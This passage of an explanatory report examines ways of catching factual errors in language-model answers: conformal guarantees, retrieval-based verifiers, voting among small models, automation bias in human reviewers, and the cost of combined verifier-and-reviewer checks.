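The guarantee makes no assumptions about the model, but it requires exchangeability, meaning that the new questions and the labelled ones must be like random draws from the same pool. A help desk that labels answers in March and launches a new product in April breaks this condition. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that the guarantee failed when the questions changed or when the input contained distracting material.

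The guarantee also holds only on average across all questions. If 5% of questions concern medication, every answer about medication could contain an error and the 90% guarantee would still hold, as long as 94.7% of the other answers were free of errors. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes an extension by Cherian and colleagues that aims to make the guarantee hold for separate groups of questions.

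An answer counts as correct even if the filter has removed all its claims. Chen and colleagues found that strict settings often left answers empty or useless, and such answers raise the method's usual accuracy figure. A weak confidence score makes this worse. The proof assumes that no two scores are equal, and *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) notes that adding random noise can break ties. But if a small model gives nearly every claim a confidence of 95, the filter chooses among them at random and is as likely to delete a right claim as a wrong one.

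At α = 10%, up to 100 answers in 1,000 can still contain a wrong claim. Raising the guarantee to 99.9% requires at least 999 labelled answers.

### Retrieval and small verifiers

Retrieval searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages it finds, so the model can answer from them rather than from memory. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 wrote biographies of little-known people about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 when each model had the person's Wikipedia page. This is one of the best results for small models on a factual task, but the test always supplied the right page, and a real search won't always find it. Pandey also found that small models often fail to use a retrieved passage.

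Retrieval also gives a verifier documents to check an answer against. MiniCheck takes a document and one sentence and estimates whether the document supports the sentence. HHEM, the program behind Vectara's leaderboard, does the same for a whole summary. Other verifiers compare a claim with each sentence of the document. In the strictest version that Chen and colleagues tried, a claim passes only if at least one sentence supports it and none contradicts it.

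Small verifiers compare well with large models. Chen and colleagues found that light checkers of this kind matched or beat language models asked to score the same claims, while using less than a hundredth of the computation. *Osiris* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter verifier that found a larger share of the hallucinations than GPT-4o did on RAGTruth, a test of answers based on retrieved documents. *HalluGuard* (2025) makes a similar claim for a small reasoning model. Both sets of figures come from the verifiers' own developers.

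Vectara's researchers acknowledge that large models also struggle to identify hallucinations, so a verifier that matches one may still be too inaccurate to rely on. Verifiers can also reject supported claims, which was VeriScore's most common mistake in the hand check by Amatya and colleagues.

The model and the verifier can also make the same mistake. If a leaflet misprints a dose and the model repeats it, a verifier that checks the answer against the leaflet will pass it. A verifier built on the same base model may also misread a clause in the same way. Suppose 25 of 100 wrong answers come from faulty documents, and the verifier catches none of these but 80% of the other 75. It misses 40 wrong answers, instead of the 20 expected from an 80% catch rate. A team should therefore measure the catch rate on its own model's errors, including those caused by faulty documents.

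### Voting among small models

In principle, a system can check an answer by having several models vote instead of comparing it with a document. If three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same errors, voting doesn't improve accuracy. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) argues that voting is a viable way to make answers more accurate and trustworthy.

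In *Better Together*, Kletz, Mitrović and colleagues (2025) tested voting among five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They built 1,000 sentences, each joining one true and one false claim with "while", and asked the models to correct any errors. The vote marked a claim as false if more than half of the models changed it. In the table, recall is the share of false claims that a model changed, and precision is the share of the claims it changed that were false.

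| System | Recall | Precision | Claims judged correctly | Sentences with both claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen | 23% | 52% | 51% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-Llama | 56% | 67% | 65% | 36% |
| Osiris | 73% | 65% | 67% | 50% |
| Mistral | 83% | 66% | 71% | 51% |
| Ministral | 56% | 81% | 72% | 53% |
| Vote of all five | 65% | 77% | 73% | 56% |

The five-model vote beat the best single model by only 1 point on claims and 3 on whole sentences. It beat the average model by 8 points on claims, which is useful to a team that doesn't know in advance which model will do best. But combining Ministral's replies to three different prompts scored 75%, slightly better than the five-model vote.

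Kletz and colleagues also wrote 100 harder sentences by hand. One of them dates *Spring Breakers*, a 2013 film, to two years after 2012. Four of the five models left the sentence unchanged and the fifth changed "two years" to "three", so voting among the models could not have produced the right answer. Mistral did best on this set, judging both claims correctly in 48% of sentences.

Half the claims in the main test were false, which makes the vote look more precise than it would be in use. The published figures imply that it also changed about 19% of the true claims. If only 100 claims in 1,000 were false, the vote would flag 65 of them along with about 175 true ones, so nearly three quarters of its flags would be false alarms. The models had no documents to consult and had to judge the claims from memory, where small models are weakest. Osiris was also not trained for this task.

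### How well people catch errors

In 2022 the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look safe and shift the blame onto the people overseeing them. In his view, an agency should have to show that its oversight works before it adopts an algorithm.

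Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest figures from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale and showed them a suggested rating for each, supposedly from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

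| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The suggestions came from a simulated system with a high error rate, and rating a mammogram takes judgement. Someone checking a notice period against a lease has much firmer evidence and should do better.

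Other studies have similar findings. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them about ten times as likely to decide correctly (the figure probably refers to odds), while wrong advice reduced their accuracy to well below its level without advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study of doctors who received suggestions during a consultation, also reports signs of overreliance.

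Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which a classifier could not distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't, so the doctors were evidently not copying its text wholesale. But this doesn't show that they would have caught its errors, because the trial did not give them wrong advice, and doctors who ignored the chatbot would have produced the same result.

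Reviewers who distrust a model can also replace its right answers with wrong ones. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Doctors with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

A reviewer who catches even 40% of errors is still better than none, and how a team organises the work affects how many errors are caught. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to the machine more when its output is harder to verify, which is a good reason to show the reviewer the relevant passage next to each answer. Written explanations from the AI are less dependable, since they don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.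 The copilot study cites work suggesting that AI training for doctors, or having doctor and model work through a case together, may help.

Reviewers can also write down their own answer before they see the model's, which removes the temptation to agree but takes longer. A team can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by slipping in answers it knows are wrong, as airport security does with fake images of weapons. This provides the evidence Green asked for and takes little extra work.

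### A combined check on 1,000 answers

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a verifier flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It flags 80 + 90 = 170 answers and releases the other 830, of which 20 are wrong. Reviewers read the flagged answers, catch 70% of the errors and correct them. They fix 56 and miss 24, so 44 wrong answers remain. If the verifier catches a share v of the errors and the reviewers catch a share r of those it flags, then:

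wrong answers left = 100 × (1 − v × r)

| Verifier catches | Reviewers catch 20% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 88 | 70 | 58 | 46 | 40 |
| 80% | 84 | 60 | 44 | 28 | 20 |
| 90% | 82 | 55 | 37 | 19 | 10 |
| 100% | 80 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 0 |

The formula multiplies the two rates, so raising the lower one by a given amount helps more. If the verifier's rate is 80% and the reviewers' is 70%, adding ten points to the reviewers' rate leaves 36 of 100 errors, while adding ten to the verifier's leaves 37. In practice the reviewers' rate is likely to matter more, because it is often lower and varies more. If reviewers caught errors at the rate of the least experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study, 84 errors would remain, or 80 with a perfect verifier. At the rate of the most experienced radiologists, 64 would remain, or 55 with a perfect verifier.

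The alternatives differ a good deal in cost. The hours below assume five minutes per answer.

| Arrangement | Answers read | Hours | Wrong answers left | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Withhold every flagged answer | 0 | 0 | 20 | 90 |
| Review flagged answers | 170 | 14 | 44 | 0 |
| Review every answer | 1,000 | 83 | 30 | 0 |

Withholding the flagged answers leaves fewer errors than having people review them, because the reviewers let 24 wrong answers through. Withholding also needs no staff. But it keeps 90 right answers from users, so it suits an assistant whose users can easily look elsewhere. With either method, 20 wrong answers reach users without anyone having read them.

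Reviewing only the flagged answers takes about 3 readings for each error corrected. Reviewing the other 830 as well corrects 14 more errors, at about 59 readings each. If a reviewer is paid $20 an hour, each extra correction costs roughly $100, which is worth paying if a typical error could lead to a wrong dose but not if it concerns opening hours. The difference in readings per correction is smaller when the verifier raises more false alarms. If it flagged 20% of the correct answers, reviewers would have to read 260 answers to find the same 80 errors.

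This comparison assumes that reviewers catch 70% of errors whether they read every answer or only the flagged ones. But people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, and only a tenth of all answers are wrong, compared with nearly half of the flagged ones. If reviewers who read every answer caught less than 56% of the errors, they would leave more than 44, which is worse than the result of reviewing only the flagged answers, despite 69 more hours of work.
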